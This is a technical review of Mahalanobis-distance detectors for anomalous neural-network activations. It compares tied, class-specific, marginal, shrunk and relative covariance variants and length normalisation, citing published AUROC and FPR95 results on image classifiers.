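# Variants of the Mahalanobis distance for detecting anomalous neural-network activations: class-conditional, tied, shrunk and relative covariance

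## What does a Mahalanobis detector compute, and how do its variants differ?

A Mahalanobis detector is a statistical test that uses the numbers inside a neural network to detect unusual inputs. An engineer fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the numbers that a chosen layer produces for ordinary inputs, and treats a new input as suspect if its numbers lie far from that distribution. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far in standard deviations of the ordinary data, so a step in a direction where the data vary little counts for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot.

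Such tests are useful because a classifier has to pick one of its classes whatever input it receives. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the detector in its present form in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their starting point was that classifiers often give highly confident answers to abnormal inputs. An operator who catches those inputs can send them to a person or decline to answer. The basic detector doesn't require retraining the network or any examples of anomalies.

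### Activations, anomalies and measures of success

The activation, or feature vector, is the vector z of d numbers that the chosen layer produces for one input. Lee and colleagues used a 34-layer ResNet, an image classifier, in which d is 512. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines SwinV2-B, a more recent image model in which d is 1,024. In-distribution data are inputs of the kind used to fit the detector; some authors call them trusted data.

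Some anomalies are much harder to detect than others. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between far and near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Far-OOD inputs differ from the in-distribution data in both content and style. The paper's example is a photograph of a house number, from the SVHN dataset, given to a detector fitted to CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Near-OOD inputs resemble the in-distribution data, as when a detector fitted to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 receives a CIFAR-10 picture, which is similar in kind but belongs to a new class.

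Papers on these detectors often report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 50% is chance. FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many anomalies at that threshold. Lee and colleagues' plain detector, fitted to CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, had an AUROC of 93.92% but an FPR95 of 45.49%.

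### The distance itself

Let μ be the mean of the in-distribution activations and Σ their covariance matrix, a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation z is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ describes an ellipsoid around μ. Its axes are the eigendirections v₁, …, v_d, which are perpendicular to one another, and the variance of the data along axis j is the eigenvalue λⱼ. Writing lⱼ = vⱼᵀ(z − μ) for how far z lies from the mean along axis j turns the formula into a plain sum:

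D²(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d.

Each term in the sum is a squared number of standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance is also the Euclidean distance in a different set of coordinates, wⱼ, obtained by dividing each lⱼ by its standard deviation √λⱼ. Every wⱼ has variance 1 and no two of them correlate, so their covariance is the identity matrix. This change of coordinates is called whitening. The squared Euclidean distance from the origin in the whitened space is w₁² + … + w_d², which is the same sum.

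In a two-dimensional example with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, a point 1 unit from the mean along the first axis scores 1²/4 = 0.25. A point 1 unit from the mean along the second axis scores 1²/0.01 = 100. Their Euclidean distances from the mean are equal, but the first point is half a standard deviation away and the second is ten standard deviations away.

The narrow direction need not line up with any single coordinate. If the same ellipse is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate has variance 2.005 and the two are almost perfectly correlated. The point (0.71, −0.71), measured from the mean, is half a standard deviation out in each coordinate, so checking one coordinate at a time would not flag it. Its score is still about 100, because the two coordinates nearly always deviate from the mean in the same direction, and here they deviate in opposite directions.

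In many dimensions, normal inputs score far from zero. If the activations are Gaussian, the squared distance of a new normal input follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 512, scores are typically about 512, give or take 32. An input exactly at the mean would be very unusual, but its score of zero would rank it as the most normal input possible.

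Whitening makes a difference on real networks. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) reports an AUROC of 89.33% for Euclidean distance from the mean and 93.92% for the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues.

### From distance to detector

The procedure is short.

1. Choose a layer. The usual choice is the penultimate one, whose output feeds the final classification step.
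2. Run in-distribution inputs through the network and store the activation of each, with its class label if the variant needs one.
3. Compute the mean or means and the covariance, then invert the covariance. Inversion requires more activations than dimensions; with fewer, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the formula divides by zero.
4. For each new input, compute its activation and its distance.
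5. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The threshold should be set on normal inputs that were not used in the fit. The fitted Gaussian adapts to the activations used to estimate Σ, so they lie closer to it than new ones do, and a threshold set on them would flag too many normal inputs later. A common convention, used by Müller and Hein and in *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022), is to set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Real activations are too far from Gaussian to safely take this threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which would give about 566 for d = 512. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank.

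### The variants

Most of the named variants differ in which mean and which covariance they use in the formula. In the table, μₖ is the mean activation of class k, μ₀ is the mean of all activations, and minₖ is the smallest value over the classes.

| Variant | Covariance | Score of an activation z |
|---|---|---|
| Class-specific | Σₖ: average of (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ over the inputs i of class k | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) |
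| Tied | Σ: the same average over all inputs, each taken around the mean of its own class | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) |
| Marginal | Σ₀: average of (zᵢ − μ₀)(zᵢ − μ₀)ᵀ over all inputs, ignoring labels | (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀) |
| Shrunk | Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αT, with α between 0 and 1 | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ_α⁻¹ (z − μₖ) |
| Relative | both Σ and Σ₀ | tied score minus marginal score |

The tied covariance is the average of the class-specific covariances, weighted by class size. It ignores differences in shape between classes, but it is estimated from all the data. The marginal covariance equals the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means around μ₀, so its ellipsoid is at least as wide as the tied covariance's in every direction.

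In the shrunk row, T is the target, a simple and stable matrix such as the identity multiplied by the average variance. With this scaled identity, α = 0 gives the tied distance, and α = 1 gives Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, up to a constant factor. Σₖ and Σ₀ can be shrunk in the same way. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative distance, which subtracts the marginal distance to cancel whatever normal and anomalous inputs have in common. Müller and Hein divide each activation by its length before fitting anything. This leaves the formulas unchanged and can be combined with any row of the table.

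A one-dimensional example shows how much the results can differ between rows. Suppose two classes are equal in size, the first with mean 0 and variance 1 and the second with mean 10 and variance 9, and an activation lies at z = 4.

- Class-specific: 16/1 = 16 to the first class and 36/9 = 4 to the second, so the score is 4.
- Tied: the shared variance is 5, the distances are 3.2 and 7.2, and the score is 3.2.
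- Marginal: the overall mean is 5 and the overall variance is 5 + 25 = 30, so the score is 1/30, or about 0.03.
- Relative: 3.2 − 0.03, or about 3.17.

The nearest class changes between the first two rows. Under the marginal fit the point is almost perfectly ordinary, since a single Gaussian has its peak in the gap between the classes, where hardly any data lie. (Shrinkage towards the average variance does nothing here, because in one dimension the average variance is the variance.)

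Authors often call a detector "class-conditional" when only its means are per class and its covariance is tied. Lee et al. and Ren et al. both describe class-conditional Gaussian distributions, but all the classes share one Σ in both papers. Kamoi and Kobayashi label the same tied detector "Conditional" to contrast it with the marginal distance, which they named. A class subscript on the covariance matrix indicates that the covariance is class-specific rather than tied. Below, "class-conditional distance" means only the smallest squared distance to any class mean, and "tied" or "class-specific" describes the covariance.

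All of these papers negate the distance and call the result a confidence score, so a higher score means a more normal input, whereas in this report higher always means more anomalous. Many authors also omit the word "squared" when they mean the squared distance. This doesn't matter for a single distance, because squaring preserves the ranking of inputs. But the relative distance is a difference of squared distances, and taking square roots before subtracting would give a different ranking.

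### Origins, and the detector of 2018

According to McLachlan, in *Mahalanobis Distance*, the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis proposed the distance in 1930 for studies of racial likeness, in which anthropologists compared groups of people by their body measurements. The usual citation is a later paper, Mahalanobis (1936), *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics*. The original version measured the distance between the means of two groups relative to a covariance matrix that both groups share, so it already used a tied covariance. Orlov, in *Mahalanobis distance*, describes the extension to a sample and a distribution.

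McLachlan illustrates the Mahalanobis distance in one dimension. Two groups with means 0 and 1 and a common variance of 1 are at distance 1. If the groups are Gaussian and of equal size, the best possible rule for assigning a new individual to one of them is wrong 30.85% of the time. Reducing the variance to 1/4 doubles the distance to 2 and lowers the error rate to 15.87%. Assigning individuals to known groups is called discriminant analysis. R. A. Fisher founded the field with a 1936 paper, and *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) connects his papers of those years to Mahalanobis's work at the time.

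Lee and colleagues brought discriminant analysis to neural networks through a piece of algebra. Suppose the activations of each class are Gaussian with a tied covariance. The log-density of z under class k is then, apart from a constant,

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The first term is the same for every class and cancels when one computes class probabilities. The rest is linear in z, as in a softmax layer, the standard last step of a classifier, which turns linear scores into probabilities. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that the activations of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian with a tied covariance. The algebra does not prove this, because a network can end in a softmax layer whatever shape its activations have. They also found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier.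 This is evidence that the fit separates the classes, but not necessarily that it describes their shape.

The algebra also suggests why the distance could detect anomalies that softmax confidence misses. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which grows as z moves away from the data in any direction, cancels out of the class probabilities but remains in the distance.

Lee and colleagues then added two refinements. The first is input perturbation. Before scoring an image x, they change every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class:

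x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D²(x)).

They score x̂ in place of x because they found that this pushes normal and anomalous inputs further apart. The second, layer combination, computes a separate tied distance at the end of each block of the network, after averaging each feature map to one number, and adds up the distances with weights from a logistic regression. Distances from the lower layers often detected anomalies better than those from the last layer.

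The results below are theirs, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers as the anomalies. FPR95 is 100% minus their reported detection rate. ODIN, the strongest competing method at the time, perturbs the input in a similar way but scores it by a rescaled softmax probability.

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |
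| Tied Mahalanobis distance, no refinements | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| with input perturbation | 98.30 | 7.74 |
| with layer combination | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| with both | 99.14 | 3.58 |

Without refinements, the distance performed better than the softmax probability but clearly worse than ODIN. The headline figure therefore depends on the refinements. Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 anomalous ones from the dataset they later tested on. A user who does not know what anomalies to expect cannot do this. They were open about this and repeated the experiments, tuning on adversarial images (normal pictures altered slightly to fool the classifier) instead of real anomalies. FPR95 then rose from 3.6% to 24.2% on house numbers, and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

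Most later work has dropped the layer combination. Müller and Hein report that the field has moved to the activations just before the classifier's final scores, and Ren and colleagues call that layer the most common choice. Gomes and colleagues still used several layers in 2022. For a detector that uses one layer and no perturbation, the comparable figure from Lee and colleagues is 93.92%, not 99.14%.

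## Should each class have its own covariance, or should all classes share one?

The plain detector of Lee and colleagues uses one covariance matrix for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. A separate matrix for each class would describe the activations more accurately, because classes vary by different amounts and in different directions, but estimating separate matrices takes far more data. In published comparisons, separate matrices helped when each class had many times more examples than the activation had dimensions, and often hurt otherwise.

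### How much data does a matrix per class need?

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so in d dimensions it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. Many transformer networks produce activations with d = 768, which gives 295,296 free entries per matrix. With 150 classes, separate matrices have 44,294,400 free entries in total, 150 times as many as one shared matrix.

The deviations of n activations from their mean span at most n − 1 directions, so a class with no more examples than dimensions has a singular covariance matrix, which has no inverse. With 100 examples in 768 dimensions, the variance is zero in at least 669 directions. Pooling the deviations of 150 such classes gives 14,850 degrees of freedom, far more than the 768 needed. The standard benchmark CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers for each image, so all 100 class matrices are singular too.

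An invertible covariance matrix can still be a poor estimate. The squared distance of a new d-dimensional Gaussian activation averages d if the covariance is known exactly, but roughly d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2) if it is estimated from n examples. For d = 768 and n = 1,300, about the size of a class in ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the average is about 1,880 instead of 768. For n = 10,000 it is about 830. The excess comes entirely from estimation error and is largest for the smallest classes, so a threshold shared by all classes would reject more of the smallest classes' normal inputs.

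### What does sharing a matrix cost?

In the sum over all n inputs that defines the tied covariance, the part that belongs to class k equals nₖΣₖ, where nₖ is the number of examples in the class. The tied matrix of K classes is therefore the weighted average

Σ = (n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂ + … + n_KΣ_K)/n.

A tied covariance averages the class covariances, and the average can fit none of the classes well. Suppose two equally large classes in one dimension, A and B, have variances of 1 and 100, so their tied variance is 50.5. Members of A then have an average squared distance of 0.02 from their class mean, and members of B an average of 1.98. An anomaly five standard deviations from the mean of A scores 25/50.5, or about 0.5, so it looks more normal than an average member of B. In many dimensions too, wide classes produce most of the false alarms and anomalies close to a narrow class are missed.

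### Why separate matrices need a log-determinant

Distances that use different matrices are not directly comparable. Suppose an activation lies 2 from the mean of A and 15 from the mean of B. Its squared distances are 4/1 = 4 and 225/100 = 2.25, so B is the nearer class. But the density of A at that point is about four times the density of B. The formula for a Gaussian density shows what is missing:

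−2 log p(z | k) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) + log det Σₖ + d log 2π.

The determinant of Σₖ is the product of its eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid. A wide class spreads the same total probability over a larger volume, so its density is lower at any given Mahalanobis distance. With the log-determinant included, A scores 4 + log 1 = 4 and B scores 2.25 + log 100 = 6.86, so A is the better match because its score is lower. If all classes share one covariance, the log-determinant is the same for each class and doesn't affect the comparison. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the distance alone for tied fits and the full log-likelihood for separate ones.

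In high dimensions, small differences in width add up. Suppose classes A and B have the same mean in 768 dimensions, but each of B's variances is 10% larger. A typical member of A has a squared distance of 768 under A's matrix and 768/1.1 = 698 under B's, so distance alone would assign it to B. The log-determinant term adds 768 × log 1.1 = 73 to B's score relative to A's, which brings it to 771, so the point is narrowly assigned to A. Without this term, the widest class tends to give the smallest distance, and one very broad class can make many anomalies look normal.

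With the correction, an input exactly at the mean of B in the one-dimensional example scores 4.6, which is more anomalous than the point two standard deviations from the mean of A. This ranking is right if the score should measure how thinly normal data cover a region, but wrong if every class should have the same false-alarm rate. In that case, an engineer can use the log-determinant to choose the class and then compare only the distance to that class with the threshold.

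### The softmax argument for sharing

Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical motive for sharing: with one Σ for all classes, the quadratic term cancels out of the class probabilities. If πₖ is the share of inputs that belong to class k, Bayes' rule then gives

P(k | z) = exp(wₖᵀz + bₖ) / ∑ⱼ exp(wⱼᵀz + bⱼ),

with wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ.

This is a softmax layer with weights wₖ and biases bₖ. Statisticians call this classifier linear discriminant analysis. If each class has its own covariance matrix, the terms −½ zᵀΣₖ⁻¹z differ between classes, so they do not cancel and the exponents are quadratic in z. This method is called quadratic discriminant analysis, and no softmax layer acting on z can reproduce its probabilities exactly.

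If the activations of each class were Gaussian and the softmax probabilities were exactly right, the classes would have to share a covariance. But a trained softmax layer guarantees neither condition, and many other distributions lead to the same softmax formula. For example, a single activation z might be a count that follows a Poisson distribution with mean λₖ in class k. Its log-probability is z log λₖ − λₖ − log z!. The last term is the same for all classes and cancels, and the rest is linear in z, so a softmax layer can give the exact class probabilities. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so classes with means 1 and 100 have variances 1 and 100. More generally, a softmax layer can be exact whenever the class densities have the form h(z) exp(wₖᵀz + cₖ), and the shared function h need not be Gaussian.

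Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and a plot of its two final outputs shows two clusters with plainly different shapes. Kamoi and Kobayashi give a geometric reason to expect this. A softmax layer compares inner products, so it depends largely on the angle of z, and the classes tend to stretch outwards from the origin, each along its own direction. A single shared covariance cannot match all of these directions. In larger networks, measured covariances also differ between classes. For layers before the last, the argument does not even apply, since no softmax acts on them directly.

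A classifier learns by maximising the probability of the correct label given the activation, whereas the best density estimate maximises the probability of the activation itself. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proves that a mixture with one component per class might not be able to do both.

### Tied and separate fits compared

Ahuja and colleagues compared Gaussians with a tied covariance, Gaussians with a covariance per class, and a mixture of several Gaussians for each class, all fitted to the same activations. A mixture can fit curved or lumpy clusters. They chose its number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. To keep the matrices invertible, they averaged neighbouring values in the larger layers and then kept only the eigendirections that account for 99.5% of the variance.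 This sometimes removed 90% of the dimensions.

They tested networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with three kinds of anomaly for each network. The results below are for a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the anomalies.

| Layer of the DenseNet | Tied, AUROC (%) | Separate, AUROC (%) | Mixture per class, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block | 77.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
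| Second-to-last block | 73.3 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Third-to-last block | 51.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

Across all nine combinations of network and anomaly, separate matrices improved the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points at the outermost layer, 6.0 at the next and 9.0 at the innermost. The mixtures gained 2.0, 5.5 and 8.1 points, so the extra components added almost nothing to what separate matrices achieved. The gains were also uneven, and on a ResNet with indoor and outdoor scenes as the anomalies, the tied fit was slightly better at both inner layers.

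Classification accuracy did not reflect these differences in detection. At the third-to-last block of the DenseNet, assigning images to the most likely class was right 89.9% of the time with the tied fit and 88.9% with the separate one, even though the tied fit's AUROC for detection was at chance.

Ahuja and colleagues use the softmax argument to explain the pattern across layers, saying that a shared covariance is a reasonable approximation at the output and a poor one in earlier layers. Their experiment on video doesn't fit this explanation. They trained a network to recognise human activities and attacked it by adding a border four pixels wide to every frame, which cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 4.2%. At the final scores before the softmax, separate matrices raised the AUROC for detecting attacked videos from 83.2% to 99.4%. One layer earlier, they raised it only from 91.7% to 92.3%.

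These experiments also suit separate matrices unusually well. The digits and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes with 5,000 or more training images per class, and the number of dimensions had already been reduced. For a detector that uses only the last layer, the average gain is 1.5 points. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) also replaces the shared covariance with one per class, but acknowledges that sharing is attractive when examples are scarce.

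Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, is the best-known detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class. It scores an activation by its density under the whole mixture, ∑ₖ πₖ p(z | k), which includes the log-determinants automatically. It also trains the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch differences between its inputs. Together with the shortcut connections of a ResNet, this should stop the network from giving anomalies the same activations as normal inputs.

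With their network trained on CIFAR-10, the density had an AUROC of 97.86% on house numbers and 91.34% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.44% and 89.39% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. Without spectral normalisation, the density still scored 96.08% and 90.94%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and Tiny ImageNet as the anomalies, the density scored 83.13% with spectral normalisation and 78.13% without it, compared with 81.53% for softmax entropy. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class for 640 dimensions, so each class's covariance matrix is singular unless it is regularised. These experiments include no tied fit, so they show that separate matrices can work well but not that they work better than a shared one.

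### Between one matrix and many

In 1989 the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed a compromise called regularized discriminant analysis. It replaces each class matrix by a weighted average of itself and the tied matrix:

Σₖ(λ) = [(1 − λ) nₖ Σₖ + λ n Σ] / [(1 − λ) nₖ + λ n].

At λ = 0 every class keeps its own matrix, and at λ = 1 they all share Σ. For any λ above zero, Σₖ(λ) has an inverse whenever Σ does. (A second parameter pulls the result towards a multiple of the identity, which is ordinary shrinkage.)

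Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 − λ shows that the formula is equivalent to adding m = λn/(1 − λ) imaginary examples with the tied covariance to each class's nₖ real ones. The tied covariance therefore has more influence on smaller classes. With 15,000 examples in total and λ = 0.1, m is 1,667, so the tied covariance gets 94% of the weight for a class with 100 real examples and 63% for a class with 1,000.

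The averaging affects narrow classes much more than wide ones. For the equal classes with variances 1 and 100, λ = 0.1 raises the smaller variance to 10 but lowers the larger only to 91. An anomaly near the narrow class therefore loses nine-tenths of its squared distance, even though λ = 0.1 looks mild. Friedman chose the parameters by cross-validation to minimise classification errors. This criterion is doubtful for a detector, because accuracy was a poor guide in the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues. The likelihood of held-out normal activations measures fit more directly.

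A hierarchical Bayesian model arrives at nearly the same matrix by another route. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, treat the class matrices as random draws from a common distribution, the inverse Wishart, whose mean is the tied covariance. A parameter ν₀ sets how closely the draws cluster around that mean. Apart from a small correction for the uncertain class mean, the expected matrix of class k given its data is

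(m Σ + nₖ Σₖ) / (m + nₖ), with m = ν₀ − d − 1.

These are again m imaginary examples, but here the model estimates m by maximising the overall likelihood of the training activations, so nobody has to tune it. The model also allows for the uncertainty in each covariance matrix by replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails.

Linderman and colleagues also tried two smaller models, because a full matrix per class still has many entries. They first whiten the activations with the marginal covariance and rotate them so that the tied matrix becomes diagonal. The diagonal model then gives each class a variance along each axis and ignores correlations. The coupled diagonal model adds one scale factor per class, because a class with above-average variance along one axis usually has above-average variance along most others.

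The table gives their AUROC for near-distribution and far-distribution anomalies. All the scores subtract a background term, so they can be compared with one another but not with plain distances.

| Normal data | Examples per class | Dimensions | Tied, near / far (%) | Full, near / far (%) | Diagonal, near / far (%) | Coupled diagonal, near / far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 89.83 / 92.42 | 90.63 / 93.50 | 89.14 / 90.86 | 88.30 / 90.70 |
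| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 80.17 / 82.98 | 79.22 / 81.20 | 79.22 / 82.88 | 78.05 / 79.29 |
| ImageNet | about 1,300 | 768 | 79.28 / 92.70 | 70.66 / 86.31 | 80.60 / 90.85 | 80.98 / 90.72 |

Full matrices helped only on CIFAR-10, where each class has about ten examples per dimension. On ImageNet they lost almost nine points on near-distribution anomalies, even with the prior pulling them towards the tied matrix. The ratio of examples to dimensions can't fully explain this, because they lost only one point on CIFAR-100, where the ratio is lower. Linderman and colleagues suspect that a single number, ν₀, is too crude a control for a matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries.

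The coupled diagonal model did best on near-distribution anomalies for ImageNet, but it beat the relative distance of Ren and colleagues, which scored 80.03%, by less than one point. It was about two points worse on far-distribution anomalies, and its classification accuracy was 76.5% against 80.4%. On this evidence, a tied matrix is a sensible default unless each class has around ten examples per dimension.

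An even smaller model gives each class a single variance, so that Σₖ is σₖ² times the identity. For 150 classes, this takes 150 numbers instead of 44 million. The model can represent a class that is wider than another, but not one that is longer in some direction. Real activations are far from round, so *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) trains the network to make them round, by penalising the divergence between each class's activations and a Gaussian of this form. This means the detector can't be used on a network that has already been trained without the penalty.

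### What if there are no labels?

The simplest option is the marginal distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all the normal data without using labels. It can detect anomalies about as well as the tied distance, which uses labels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, Kamoi and Kobayashi measured an AUROC of 93.92% for both. With the two refinements of Lee and colleagues, the marginal distance reached 99.10% and the tied distance 99.14%. However, house numbers are far-distribution anomalies, and a single Gaussian is still a poor choice if anomalies may fall in the gaps between groups of normal data.

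If the network is a classifier, its predictions can serve as labels. Otherwise, an engineer can cluster the activations and treat the clusters as classes. A common method, k-means, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared Euclidean distance from each activation to its nearest centre. A Gaussian mixture fits the clusters' means and covariances together and gives each activation a probability of belonging to each cluster.

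The arguments about sharing apply even more strongly to clusters, because the number of clusters is itself uncertain. Under the Bayesian information criterion, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by ½ log n, where n is the number of activations. With 15,000 activations in 768 dimensions, a new cluster with its own full covariance matrix adds 296,065 parameters and has to raise the log-likelihood by about 95 per activation. A new cluster that shares the common matrix adds 769 parameters and has to raise it by only 0.25 per activation. With separate full matrices, the criterion will therefore tend to select very few clusters, even if the data contain more groups.

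Clustering also makes the detector more vulnerable to contaminated data. If the supposedly normal inputs include similar anomalies, these may get their own cluster, and later anomalies of the same kind will lie close to its centre and score as normal. Some older methods use cluster size as a warning. Linderman and colleagues cite Shotwell and Slate (2011), who fitted a mixture model that infers the number of clusters from the data and treated members of very small clusters as outliers.

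## How far do real activations depart from the Gaussian model, and does rescaling them help?

The tied distance assumes that classes are Gaussian and share a covariance, and both assumptions fail for many current image classifiers. Detection suffers in particular because activations vary far more in length than they would under this model. Dividing every activation by its length before the fit corrects for this with little computation. In a test on 44 ImageNet classifiers, it reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, although detection got worse for three of them.

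### What the model predicts about length

The length of an activation, ‖z‖, is its Euclidean distance from the origin. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, its squared length averages tr Σ + ‖μ‖², where tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Müller and Hein also derive the variance of the squared length, working along the eigendirections because the coordinates are independent there. Their expression simplifies to

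Var(‖z‖²) = ∑ⱼ (2λⱼ² + 4μⱼ²λⱼ),

where μⱼ is the position of the mean along axis j.

Suppose that each of SwinV2-B's 1,024 dimensions had variance 1 and that a class mean lay 32 units from the origin. The squared length of the class's activations would average 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 78. Their length would be about 45.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so nearly all of them would have lengths within a few per cent of √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²).

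The lengths of Gaussian activations concentrate around their average like this only if many axes contribute. If ten axes held nearly all the variance and the mean were at the origin, the lengths would have a standard deviation of more than 20% of their average, even for perfectly Gaussian activations. A fair comparison must therefore use the network's own eigenvalues. Müller and Hein did this by drawing samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B. The samples varied little in length, while the real training activations varied much more, both between and within classes, and their lengths had heavy tails.

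The average squared length of activations in class k is tr Σₖ + ‖μₖ‖², whether or not they are Gaussian. If classes differ in average squared length by more than their means can explain, they don't share a covariance. An unexpectedly wide spread of squared lengths within a single class can also mean that the class is not Gaussian.

### Tests of the two assumptions

Direct tests have been less favourable to the tied Gaussian model than the evidence from Lee and colleagues, which came mainly from classification accuracy. For some years, researchers treated the model as settled. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), for example, calls it "empirically validated" and cites Lee and colleagues.

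Gomes and colleagues applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of numbers follows a bell curve, to a DenseNet's activations, one coordinate and class at a time. The earlier layers were close to Gaussian, but the last block sometimes was not. They caution that a vector can be far from Gaussian even if each of its coordinates looks Gaussian alone. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* reports the opposite pattern, in which one Gaussian per class fits adequately at the penultimate layer and increasingly poorly at layers further from the output.

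*Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) tested the 2,048 coordinates of Inception-v3, an older image classifier, on ImageNet, and every one failed a normality test at the 1% level. With enough data, though, such a test rejects even trivial departures from normality. A coordinate pooled over many classes would also fail even if each class were perfectly Gaussian around its own mean.

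*Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) found that, across several convolutional networks and datasets, long-tailed distributions such as the Weibull fit activations better than the Gaussian, and that the tails lengthen with depth. It also found that when one coordinate is extreme, others often are too. This would make some activations large in many coordinates at once, which a Gaussian with the same covariance would not reproduce.

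Müller and Hein tested modern ImageNet classifiers with quantile plots, which compare the sorted values of a sample with those expected from a Gaussian. They subtracted the class mean from each training activation and plotted the results along three directions. The activations of two transformers, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The exception was a vision transformer (ViT) with nearly Gaussian activations, which had been trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

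To test whether classes share a covariance, Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the tied variance. In whitened coordinates, the difference between the two covariances is

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σₖ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2).

For a unit vector u, uᵀAu is the relative error of the tied variance for class k along u. If it is 0.5, the class's variance in that direction is 50% larger than the tied variance. They square this error and average it over all directions, which gives [2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²] / [d(d + 2)], and then average the result over the classes.

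The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. Taking square roots gives a typical error in the tied variance of about 50% for the first two models and 22% for the third. Estimation error explains little of this, because with 1,300 images per class, Gaussian classes with the same true covariance would score only about 2/1,300, or 0.0015.

Detection was also much worse on SwinV2-B than on the augreg ViT, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). Müller and Hein took their anomalies from NINCO, a collection of photographs from which people have removed anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. The tied distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on the augreg ViT.

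### Why short activations pass as normal

Multiplying an activation by a factor α changes its squared distance to the mean of class k to

α² zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2α zᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

For large α the first term dominates, so the score grows with the square of the activation's length. At α = 0 only the last term remains, the squared distance from the origin to the class mean. Whether a very short activation looks anomalous therefore depends on how far the nearest class mean is from the origin, measured with the tied covariance.

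In SwinV2-B, whether the detector flags an anomaly depends strongly on the length of its activation. Müller and Hein multiplied the activations of the NINCO images, which served as the anomalies, by a factor α and left the ImageNet activations unchanged. The detector caught every NINCO image at α = 2 and accepted every one at α = 0.5. It also accepted them all at α = 0, where every NINCO activation is zero, because zero is not far enough from the ImageNet activations in Mahalanobis distance to be flagged.

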